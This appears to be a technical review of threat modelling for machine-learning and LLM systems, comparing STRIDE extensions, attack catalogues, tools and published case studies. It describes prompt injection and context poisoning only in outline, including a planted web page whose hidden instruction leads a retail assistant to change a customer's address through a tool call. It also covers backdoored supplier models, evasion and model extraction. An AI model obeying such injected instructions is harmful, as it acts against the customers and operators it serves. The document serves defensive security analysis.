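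Jaal and Bahsi find failure mode and effects analysis complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering, and they think it is unclear how the resulting threats relate to the data-flow diagram.

### Adding a category

ASTRIDE, by Bandara and colleagues, adds the letter A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning (planting false material in an agent's memory or context), unsafe tool calls, and subversion of the agent's reasoning. In its automated analysis, several models that can read images each list the threats they find in the diagram, and a language model merges the lists and gives the category, component and mitigation for each threat.

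In one example, a model not yet fine-tuned for the task found only prompt injection, at the component that processes prompts. After fine-tuning, it also found context poisoning in the reasoning component and unsafe calls in the component that runs tools. This is evidence that fine-tuning had an effect, but not that the seventh class helped.

The new class, A, overlaps with all the others because it names a kind of system, while the six original classes each name a violated property. If an injected instruction makes the retailer's assistant reveal another customer's order, the threat belongs under both A and information disclosure. Applying A to the assistant's five processes would add only five cells, which is little extra work for a reminder, but the analyst would still have to work out what to ask in each cell.

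Nagaraja and Bahsi divide threats into conventional, adversarial and conversational groups without adding a letter to STRIDE. Conversational threats are attacks, mainly prompt injection, that come through the user's input or through outside sources that feed the language model. Each threat also keeps its STRIDE class, so prompt injection is both conversational and tampering. Analysts don't have to choose between A and the other letters, because the group describes how the attack arrives and the class describes what it violates.

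The groups are harder to distinguish. A patient's record that a model memorised in training is a typical target of adversarial attacks, but an attacker may obtain it by asking the model in conversation. For the retailer, the group such a threat belonged to would matter little, as long as the analyst considered both the training data and the model's answer.

### Attaching a catalogue of known attacks

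Analysts can use catalogues to find specific attacks that general threat classes don't list. MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, groups attack techniques by tactic, meaning an attacker's intermediate goal, such as gaining access or removing data. In 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 14 tactics and 58 techniques in ATLAS. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of the ten main threats to applications that use language models. Analysts can also use the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

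Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose drawing the data-flow diagram first and then applying ATLAS, the OWASP list or STRIDE to it. The analyst records each threat that affects the application and the matching ATLAS tactics and mitigations. They plan to have a language model do much of this work. In an early trial, ChatGPT responded to a vague request by prompting the user to choose a framework.

Nagaraja and Bahsi made a complete selection of threat classes, starting with ATLAS and comparing it with the OWASP list as both stood in October 2024. Seven of OWASP's ten entries had an equivalent in ATLAS. Of the other three, they added insecure output handling and excessive agency to their own list but left out overreliance. Without the comparison, they would have had no entry for excessive agency, which largely determines how much damage a prompt injection can do.

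Such comparisons involve judgement. Jedrzejewski and colleagues pair insecure output handling with the ATLAS technique of extracting a model's standing instructions, whereas Nagaraja and Bahsi found no equivalent for it. Codes can also change meaning between editions. LLM06 stood for sensitive information disclosure in the OWASP list that both teams used, but it stands for excessive agency in the 2025 edition. Writing only "LLM06" beside a data flow may therefore mislead the next reader, so the record should include the edition.

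A catalogue's main weakness is that it lists only known attacks. It also lacks the table's systematic coverage, because an analyst can work through a list of attacks without considering every element of the diagram. ATLAS is organised by the attacker's goals, so the analyst still has to decide where in the diagram each technique applies.

### Putting machine-learning assets into the diagram

Some methods link threats to the diagram's symbols. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a diagram editor that adds 72 symbols for AI assets to the usual ones. Each symbol has a category, such as data, model or infrastructure, which the tool uses to look up threats in ATLAS, in an OWASP catalogue and in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

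The method has seven steps. The user names the most important asset and security goal, then draws the system. The tool extracts the assets and suggests threats. The user then selects the relevant threats, looks up controls and, if necessary, estimates the remaining financial risk.

Von der Assen and colleagues used the tool with a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The firm's main goal was to keep customer data confidential. The tool found ten assets in the diagram and showed the four relevant to that goal. For customer information, the most important of them, it suggested six threats. The team excluded three that arise during model development, because nobody would train a model on the customer data. Of the remaining three, the firm already knew about one, theft from its existing customer database. The two new threats were that prompts could leak sensitive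 data and that the model's output could contain it.

An analyst who shortens the list by filtering for a single goal at the start could miss the cause of an attack. The firm gave integrity a low priority because an adviser would check every letter. But the case files came from an outside service, and an instruction hidden in one could make the model include another customer's data in its output. That attack would breach integrity first and then confidentiality. Von der Assen and colleagues also found that users still had to discard less relevant threats themselves.

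Simpler schemes divide the attack surface into a few parts. Bandara and colleagues describe ADMIn as sorting threats into attacks on datasets, models and inputs. Mauri and Damiani report that Wilhjelm and Younis divide a model into input, processing and output. Both schemes are easy to remember, but they fit the retailer's assistant imperfectly. A retrieved passage is part of a dataset while it is in the vector index and part of an input once the orchestrator adds it to a prompt. A bad tool call damages the customer records, which neither scheme would lead an analyst to examine.

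### Which class evasion belongs to

Evasion is a useful test of the six classes because the attacker may do nothing except choose his own input. Jaal and Bahsi file it under tampering with the query flow. Marshall and colleagues liken targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, on the grounds that the attacker now controls the model. They liken random misclassification, and attacks that only lower the model's confidence in the right answer, to a temporary denial of service.

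Security researcher Johann Rehberger had trouble classifying evasion when he analysed Husky AI, a program he had built to recognise pictures of huskies. In his 2020 Embrace The Red blog post, *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, he reports that most attacks on machine learning fitted STRIDE easily, but that attacks made by querying the model did not. He decided to call these spoofing because the attacker tricks the program into misclassifying an image, but in the post's appendix he lists such an attack as tampering.

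Mauri and Damiani's definitions do not settle which threat class applies either. Suppose a customer rewords a fraudulent refund request until the retailer's filter lets it through. He is authorised to submit requests and has changed only his own message. The filter produced the answer, nobody denies that it did, and the answer reveals nothing else. Authorisation, integrity, authenticity, non-repudiation and confidentiality therefore all hold. The sixth property, availability, fails only if a wrong answer counts as not useful. The attack would then be a denial of service, although it would not look like one to the customer, whose request succeeded.

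The choice of class can also affect a threat's priority. Marshall and colleagues rate the kinds of evasion they compare to elevation of privilege as "critical", and those they compare to denial of service as only "important". This order may be wrong for a particular system. Random errors in a filter that protects large payments could do more harm than a targeted error in one that sorts mail.

### Whether six classes are enough

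The case for keeping six classes is that they exist to prompt questions. A team needs a list of threats and controls, but it does not need to agree on which class each threat belongs to. If one analyst files evasion under tampering and another files it under spoofing, both have found it, and both can add altered examples to the training data or limit queries. Hernan and colleagues gave similar advice about ordinary software, telling readers not to worry about labels. Analysts check the inference process against all six classes anyway, so they could arrive at evasion from any of them.

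The objection is that a threat with no natural place in STRIDE is easy to miss. Everyone who classified evasion above already knew about it. Marshall and colleagues organised their guidance around an existing taxonomy of machine-learning failures, and Jaal and Bahsi also drew on published taxonomies. Their results show that people can fit a known attack into STRIDE, but not that they can use it to discover an unknown one. Because a threat that nobody thought of leaves no gap in the finished list, an analyst could not detect the omission by reading the list.

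The six classes therefore seem adequate for recording threats but too general for analysts to find the ML-specific ones without other help. Rewording the questions and using a catalogue both help. Adding a class helps less, because an analyst who has not heard of context poisoning will not think of it just because the table has a column for agents.

### Where to record a threat that touches several elements

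Suppose an attacker publishes a web page containing an instruction to change the current customer's delivery address. The page enters through the flow from the public web sites (8), and document indexing stores it as passages in the vector index (9). The passage containing the instruction later reaches inference through the orchestrator (10, 12). The instruction takes effect when the orchestrator carries out the resulting tool call (13) and changes the address in the customer records (15).

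The attack touches six flows, three processes and two stores, each of which has a tampering cell. The orchestrator also has a cell for elevation of privilege. One planted page could therefore fill 12 of the diagram's 105 cells, and a reader who counted entries would think the system had 12 separate problems.

Nagaraja and Bahsi accept double entries so that each team finds the threat in its own part of the list. They also say that the teams need to know about each other's measures to choose an economical combination. A single record with several controls serves both purposes. The next table shows what such a record might contain if different teams ran the parts of the invented assistant.

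| Stage | Element | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | Web pages (8) | Approved sites only | Search team |
| Is prepared | Document indexing | Removal of hidden text | Search team |
| Waits | Vector index | A source address for each passage, so that staff can delete it | Search team |
| Persuades the model | Inference | Training to resist injection | Data scientists |
| Takes effect | Orchestrator | Confirmation of the new address by the customer | Application developers |

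The record belongs at the point of entry (8), because that shows which outsider the threat comes from. If the analyst filed it at the orchestrator, it would sit beside injections from customers' own messages, and a reader might assume that screening those messages stops all the injections. The orchestrator's cell for elevation of privilege should still refer to the record.

The threat also stays open until the retailer has checked the controls it relies on. Resistance to injection lowers the number of successful attacks, but the customer's confirmation is still necessary. If the application developers later remove the confirmation step to make the service faster, they can see from the record which threat they have reopened.

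### A procedure for choosing

An analyst can combine the useful parts of these methods in five steps:

1. **Fix the element type.** If the element is a model, separate the stored file from the code that runs it and from any outside supplier.
2. **Take the classes from the STRIDE-per-element table.** These ensure that the analyst visits every element.
3. **Ask of each class what would remain if access control and encryption worked perfectly.** The reworded questions can help here.
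4. **Add entries from a catalogue** that apply to the element and that the questions did not bring up.
5. **Drop what the design rules out**, and write down the reason.

The third step also finds some conventional threats. For example, a logged-in customer who types a database command into a badly written form gets past even perfect access control and encryption. The analyst decides whether a surviving threat is ML-specific by asking whether it works through something the model has learned or computes. The database command does not, but it still needs a control.

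The last step depends on the quality of the reasons. Rehberger considered an attacker who uploads many wrongly labelled images, and marked the threat as not applicable because Husky AI does not learn from users' images. Anyone can check that reason against the design, and if the program starts learning from uploads, analysts can see from the note which threat to reconsider. The law firm's reason for excluding development-time threats was similar.

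Nagaraja and Bahsi's reason for excluding overreliance is weaker. They were not studying the model's tendency to invent facts, so they assumed that its outputs were trustworthy. That is a legitimate limit for a paper, but a hospital that made the same assumption in its own threat model would leave out the danger of a doctor following wrong advice, even though nothing in the design prevents it.

Analysts often drop a threat because an attacker would have limited access, and some evidence supports this reasoning. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compares the attackers in academic papers with how organisations use AI. It found that access to training data and models is often restricted in practice, while researchers tend to assume that attackers control large shares of the data or can send very many queries. But all six kinds of attack it studied,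 including poisoning, evasion and model stealing, can apply in practice. A restriction therefore usually justifies giving a threat lower priority. It justifies dropping the threat only if code or the system's structure enforces the restriction and the attack cannot work within it.

### The procedure on three elements

The table shows how the steps work together on three elements of the invented assistant: the base-model supplier, the flow of past conversations from the log to data preparation (2), and the inference process. Their element types give them two, three and six threat classes, respectively.

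| Element | Class | Perfect access control and encryption would stop | Would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model supplier | S | A false download site poses as the supplier | – |
| | R | The supplier denies having delivered a version | – |
| Past conversations (2) | T | Somebody alters them on the way | A customer wrote them to influence training |
| | I | Somebody reads them on the way | Personal data reaches the training set and later the answers |
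| | D | Somebody blocks the transfer | One customer's messages make up most of the sample |
| Inference | S | A false server collects prompts | – |
| | T | An intruder alters the running program | An injection overrides the instructions |
| | R | Somebody deletes the record of an answer | The record is complete, but nobody can tell which passage caused the answer |
| | I | An intruder reads the server's memory | The model repeats training examples |
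| | D | Outsiders flood the server | A logged-in customer requests very long answers |
| | E | An intruder uses an administrator's account | A customer's request exploits a flaw in the serving software |

For repudiation by the supplier, the relevant protection is a digital signature, which uses the same kind of cryptography as encryption.

Nothing remains in the supplier's rows, but the supplier might still deliver a model with a backdoor. The analyst finds this threat in the catalogue step, because both ATLAS and the OWASP list include supply-chain attacks. The supplier's rows have no cell for it, so the analyst records it as tampering at fine-tuning, the first element that the retailer controls.

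Using the catalogues, the analyst also identifies model extraction at inference, which the questions did not reveal in this run. For the past conversations, the catalogues list training-data poisoning, which is already in the table, and prompt injection, which may apply because the flow carries customers' text.

The analyst can drop two threats to the flow of past conversations. A blocked transfer matters little because fine-tuning runs only every few weeks and can wait for the connection to be repaired. Prompt injection doesn't apply because ordinary code prepares the data and no language model reads the text at that stage. The note should add that prompt injection would apply if the retailer started to clean or label conversations with a language model, since a team might easily do this without seeing it as a security change.

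The flaw in the serving software stays on the list as a conventional threat. It is unrelated to what the model has learned, and the retailer deals with it by installing updates and limiting what the server is allowed to do.

### When STRIDE-per-interaction serves better

Both healthcare studies used STRIDE-per-element. Nagaraja and Bahsi chose it because it ties each threat to a component, which makes the results easier for people with little technical knowledge to follow. It also suits a first analysis of a machine-learning system, because the analyst must examine even the data stores and processes that have no direct contact with outsiders.

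STRIDE-per-interaction is more useful when the danger depends on which components are communicating. A request from the orchestrator to the customer records (15) is normal, but whether it is safe depends on which customer the orchestrator is acting for. An analyst is more likely to ask about this when examining the exchange than when examining the database alone.

It also suits systems that rely heavily on hosted models and outside tools. The retailer cannot inspect another company's service, so most of what it can control is the requests it sends and how it handles the replies. The approach also works for small changes to a system that has already had a full analysis. If the retailer connected a new refund agent to the assistant, it could examine the exchanges with that agent first and then look for effects elsewhere.

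The method is weaker when an attack crosses several exchanges. The planted page involves five of the assistant's fourteen connected pairs, starting with the web sites and document indexing and ending with the orchestrator and the customer records. In each exchange, one authorised program passes data to another in the expected format, so the analyst sees the threat only if he keeps track of who wrote the page from one pair to the next. He would also need to look inside the elements for problems such as an inference cache that mixes up two customers' answers.

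## What published analyses found, and how reliable the method is

Published analyses differ on which element type has the most threats. Much of the difference comes from how researchers drew the diagrams and what they counted, so the totals need adjusting before they can be compared.

### Threat counts in the healthcare study

Jaal and Bahsi identified 18 threats to the machine-learning part of a remote patient-monitoring system: ten on data flows, three on the data store and five on processes. They class eight as adversarial (ML-specific) and ten as conventional. The paper lists only some of them, but Jaal's thesis, which Bahsi supervised, has the full list.

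Flows have the most threats in total partly because there are more of them. The machine-learning part has four processes, one store (the model registry) and nine flows, six of which the study assessed. The store has the most threats per element, with three, compared with 1.7 per assessed flow and 1.25 per process.

These averages are still slightly inaccurate. One of the five process entries concerns only the central healthcare system, which is not among the four machine-learning processes. Other entries cover several elements at once, such as a loss of confidentiality on three flows. The next table includes the central system and counts each threat once for every element it applies to.

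| Element type | Elements assessed | Entries in the list | Pairings | Pairings per element | Pairings labelled ML-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | 6 | 10 | 12 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Data store | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Processes | 5 | 5 | 9 | 1.8 | 3 |

The data store still has the highest average number of threats, but that average comes from a single registry. The flow that returns predictions also has three threats, all specific to ML: model extraction, membership inference and reconstruction of training data. No other element in the diagram has as many ML-specific threats.

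The registry's only threat labelled ML-specific is reprogramming of the model. The label is doubtful because this threat has the same cause, weak access control, as the replacement threat, which the study calls conventional. If both were conventional, the totals would change from eight ML-specific and ten conventional threats to six and twelve, and the registry would have no ML-specific threats.

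The 18 entries describe only 11 different threats, and all except reprogramming appear on flows. An analyst who examined only the six flows would therefore have found almost all the threats, but not every way of carrying them out. Model theft, for example, appears three times. The attacker may intercept the model on its way to the registry, exploit faulty access control at the registry, or get into the training and tuning processes. Encrypting the flow would stop only the interception.

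The list also omits threats that the analysis covers. Jaal discusses spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege for every process, but no entry lists any of them as the threat itself. The thesis treats them mainly as conventional steps towards other attacks. Denial of service appears only once, on the flow that carries patients' data to the model, because the training processes run rarely and interrupting them does less harm. These omissions lower the count most for processes, since they are the only assessed elements open to all six classes of threat.

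At least one omission looks accidental. Jaal describes eavesdropping on the queries as a severe privacy threat, but the confidentiality entry for flows lists three other flows and leaves out the queries.

Jaal also checked how well Microsoft's threat trees fitted three of the elements. For the flow of training data, the tampering tree covered everything relevant, including replay, where an attacker resends certain data until the model gives it too much weight. For the registry, some branches did not apply. For the data engineering process, the most useful branch of the tampering tree concerned malicious code in a library, and the tree covered problems with the data itself poorly. Analysts using these trees would get less help with a process than with a flow, which may be another reason the process count is low.

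The four experts who reviewed the work answered 27 questions and agreed that all 11 threats were relevant. Jaal concludes that the study found all the relevant ML-specific threats, but the survey cannot support this because the experts were judging a finished list. One of them also suggested backdoor attacks, which the thesis leaves out as conventional. According to the later paper, however, backdoors can target the development of a model.

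### Three methods on one mail-processing system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared three methods by applying each to the same software from a small or medium-sized firm. The software reads emails and attachments from customers and produces market reports for them, using language models running on Microsoft's Azure service. Its data-flow diagram has ten processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities.

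The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 results to eight studies, and chose three methods from them. One is a framework for AI as a service (AIaaS), which lists STRIDE threats for each group of assets. The others are ADMIn, which sorts attacks by dataset, model and input, and ThreatFinderAI, the diagram editor with symbols for AI assets. To compare the results, the researchers matched each threat to one of the ten OWASP categories.

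| OWASP category | AIaaS framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | – | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |
| Total | 10 at processes, 5 at flows | 10 at processes, 8 at flows | 10 at processes, 11 at flows |

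None of the methods found threats in five other categories: supply-chain vulnerabilities, improper output handling, excessive agency, system prompt leakage and misinformation. The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system. Of the nine that did, the AIaaS framework covered three and the other two methods covered four each, and a team using all three methods would still have covered only four. The worst single gap is that the AIaaS framework missed prompt injection, since the system's input is mail from outside the firm.

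The methods may have raised related threats in some of the categories that appear empty, because Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assigned a threat to a category only if the match was clear. They also examined only four processes that they treat as using generative AI (elsewhere they say there are three) and the flows into and out of them. They assessed none of the seven stores and neither of the two entities, so the study provides no evidence about threats to stores. This restriction may also have hidden some supply-chain threats, although the researchers attribute the lack of these threats to the methods, which have no symbols or catalogue entries for things like third-party libraries.

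Among the elements it examined, each method has ten entries for the four processes, or 2.5 per process, compared with an average of about 0.5 to 1 per flow. In Jaal and Bahsi's study, flows ranked slightly above processes. Part of the difference comes from where attacks are recorded. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI put prompt injection at the process that acts on the text, whereas Jaal and Bahsi put evasion at the flow that carries the altered input. Both attacks arrive in a flow and take effect in a process, so either placement is defensible, but the choice affects which element type appears more dangerous.

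Seven members of the firm's development team then rated the methods on seven aspects, using a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI had the highest average on every aspect, including the effort of regular use. But the developers had only read a report describing the methods, the threats found and the OWASP coverage, and had not used any of the methods. Their ratings of effort were therefore expectations, and the coverage results may have influenced their other ratings.

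In their written comments, they described prompt injection, data poisoning and disclosure of sensitive information as the most valuable findings. One developer wrote about data leaking through cloud interfaces, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". To adopt a method, they wanted templates, brief training and integration with their existing work-tracking system. ADMIn scored lower on several aspects, perhaps because the firm trains no models of its own and one of the method's three attack surfaces hardly applied.

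### Likelihood ratings for a pedestrian detector

Counting threats gives an unlikely attack the same weight as a probable one. In *SecMLOps*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also rated likelihood, for a system that detects pedestrians in camera images and is intended for uses such as self-driving cars. They rated all six STRIDE classes for each of the 16 elements in their diagram, including combinations that the STRIDE-per-element table leaves out, which gives 96 ratings.

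| Element type | Elements | High | Medium | Low | High or medium per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entities | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Processes | 4 | 1 | 17 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Data flows | 7 | 3 | 13 | 26 | 2.3 |
| Data stores | 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 3.0 |

Processes have by far the most high or medium ratings per element, but only one of the six high ratings, which is for denial of service at the process that runs the deployed detector. The other five concern the raw images. Two are for spoofing and tampering at the source of the images, and three are for spoofing, tampering and denial of service on the flow that brings them in. Stores have no high ratings, although they have more high or medium ratings per element than flows do.

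Since Zhang and colleagues filled in every combination, their matrix also allows a rough check of the STRIDE-per-element table. The table covers 58 of the 96 combinations, if none of the stores is a log. Of those 58, 41 (71%) are rated high or medium, compared with seven (18%) of the 38 that the table leaves out. On these ratings, an analyst who followed the table would have skipped 40% of the combinations and missed 15% of the threats rated high or medium.

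Two of the seven missed threats, however, are rated high: tampering at the source of incoming images and spoofing of the flow that carries them. The first is the same gap that the labelling contractor exposed in the invented support assistant. The other five are tampering at the supplier of pretrained models, denial of service at the image source, and repudiation at each of the three stores.

This check is only partly independent. People in different roles, such as a solution architect and a data scientist, agreed the ratings in discussions, working from known attack patterns rather than a record of incidents. Anyone trained in STRIDE would expect the combinations in the table to matter more, and may have rated them accordingly.

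The ratings also do not always match the text. Zhang and colleagues write that the deployed detector faces a high risk from adversarial examples (inputs altered to evade detection), but they rate the likelihood of tampering there as medium. A severe impact could explain the difference, because the letters in the matrix show only likelihood, while a colour code shows harm.

### Scoring attack paths instead of elements

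A threat at one element is often only one step in an attack, so its likelihood and harm are hard to judge in isolation. In their 2026 risk assessment of a healthcare assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore start from three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records, and disrupting access to the system. For each goal, they draw a tree of the ways to reach it, using the threats from their earlier STRIDE analysis.

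They break each goal down into specific risks, such as a wrong diagnosis, score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and multiply the two scores to get the risk level. The likelihood score is based on the most feasible path to that outcome. For instance, an injection that directly changes a treatment suggestion is more likely to succeed than one that first has to take over the orchestrator in several stages. This also avoids double counting, because an attack that passes through five elements is still one path.

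The likelihood scores are judgements about how much an attacker has to know and how difficult the attack is. A companion study by the same researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, tries to base them on public data. It uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws. The exploitability of a step is

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

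The four factors describe how close the attacker must get (attack vector), how much success depends on special conditions (attack complexity), what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user must act. A higher score means an easier attack. Each step takes its factor values from a comparable published vulnerability, or from an estimate by analogy if there is none.

If an attacker can choose between several steps, the highest score counts, because he will choose the easiest. If he needs all of them, the lowest score counts. A whole path has a set of alternative preconditions P, such as control of the channel that carries prompts, followed by the attack V, such as the injection itself:

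E(path) = min(E(P), E(V*))

Here V* is the attack with its complexity adjusted to the preconditions. Impact enters only once, at the goal.

Nagaraja and Bahsi conclude that conventional, adversarial and conversational threats often converge on a few dominant paths with shared choke points, where one defence can interrupt several attacks. They mention authentication boundaries, the orchestration logic and tool connections as typical places for such defences. Their tree for interfering with medical procedures has five main branches, of which only tampering with the model requires the attacker to change it. The other four are prompt injection, mismanaged sessions, orchestration errors and interception of the user's web session.

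The adjustment from V to V* can make a system look safer than it is. An attack counts as highly complex if at least half of its alternative preconditions are highly complex. In one of the study's examples, an attacker has two easy ways to reach the prompt channel, and the defender makes one of them harder. Because half of the routes are now highly complex, the injection itself counts as highly complex too. With the standard CVSS weights, its exploitability score falls from about 2.8 to 1.6, although the attacker can still use the other route as easily as before.

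This treatment of ties, which Nagaraja and Bahsi call conservative, tends to understate the threat because high complexity lowers the score. For example, their preconditions include both an outsider who steals a user's account and a malicious user who has his own. Two-factor login hinders the outsider but not the malicious user, who can log in and type his injection. Scoring each route separately and taking the highest score would avoid the problem.

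The scores are also less precise than they appear. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite Bahar and Wazan's finding that CVSS scores vary too little to distinguish individual attacks on language models, though they expect the scores of whole paths to differ more. Even so, a small difference between two paths would be a poor reason to spend money on defending one and not the other, especially if some steps were scored by analogy.

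### How many threats an analysis misses

Two measures describe the quality of a threat list. Precision is the share of listed threats that are valid, and recall is the share of valid threats that are on the list. If an analyst lists 30 threats, 27 of which are valid, and the system has 60 valid threats in all, the list has 90% precision and 45% recall.

Reviewers can judge precision by reading the list of threats. The four experts accepted all 11 of Jaal and Bahsi's threats, which is evidence of good precision but not of good recall. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to know which threats are missing. In the OWASP comparison, the three methods covered between 33% and 44% of the applicable categories. This is a crude measure of recall because a single match counts as full coverage of a category, and any threat that OWASP's list also lacks goes undetected.

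Experiments on STRIDE itself suggest that its weakness is recall. *A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) found that the method is relatively slow and that analysts using it tend to overlook threats, according to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues.

Both problems probably carry over to machine-learning systems and may be worse there. The invented support assistant has 105 cells, which would take almost nine hours to go through at five minutes each. Asking a second question about ML-specific threats in each cell would roughly double that. The analyst also needs to know both security and machine learning, because a security engineer may never have heard of membership inference and a data scientist may not think of a false inference server.

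The value of the diagram is less certain. Mbaka and colleagues (2025) studied people checking whether a STRIDE analysis was complete. According to a summary by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, written descriptions of the system and of the threats were sometimes more useful for this than the diagram. The diagram may still be useful for finding threats in the first place, which is a different task.

The result fits a difficulty with machine-learning systems, since a data-flow diagram alone does not show who wrote the text that a flow carries. Without notes on who wrote the text, a reviewer could easily accept an analysis that omits indirect prompt injection.

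Tools can shorten the work, but they are limited by their catalogues. ThreatFinderAI suggests threats automatically but missed the same five OWASP categories as the two manual methods. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also had to redraw the system in its notation and translate the results back to the original diagram. They propose that future tools extract the diagram from source code and read lists of a system's software dependencies, which could help with supply-chain threats.

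Language models that derive threats from a diagram need the same two measurements. The tool by Bandara and colleagues found more kinds of threat in an example after fine-tuning, but a longer list may contain more invented threats as well as more real ones. A fair test would use a diagram that was not in the model's training data and compare the model's list with one that people had prepared separately. The score should count omitted threats, since readers have little reason to look for them when the list is fluent and plausible.

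A team can estimate how many threats it has missed by having two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 20 valid threats to the support assistant, the other finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second analyst found 12 of the first one's 20 threats, or 60%. If the second analyst also found 60% of all the threats, there are about 40 in total. Together the two analysts found 32, so about eight are still missing.

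This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that all threats are equally easy to find. If both use the same catalogue, they will tend to find and miss the same threats, and the estimate of missed threats will be too low. Pairing a security engineer with a data scientist would bring in more knowledge, but it could make the estimate too high, because two specialists' findings may overlap little even when together they have found nearly everything.
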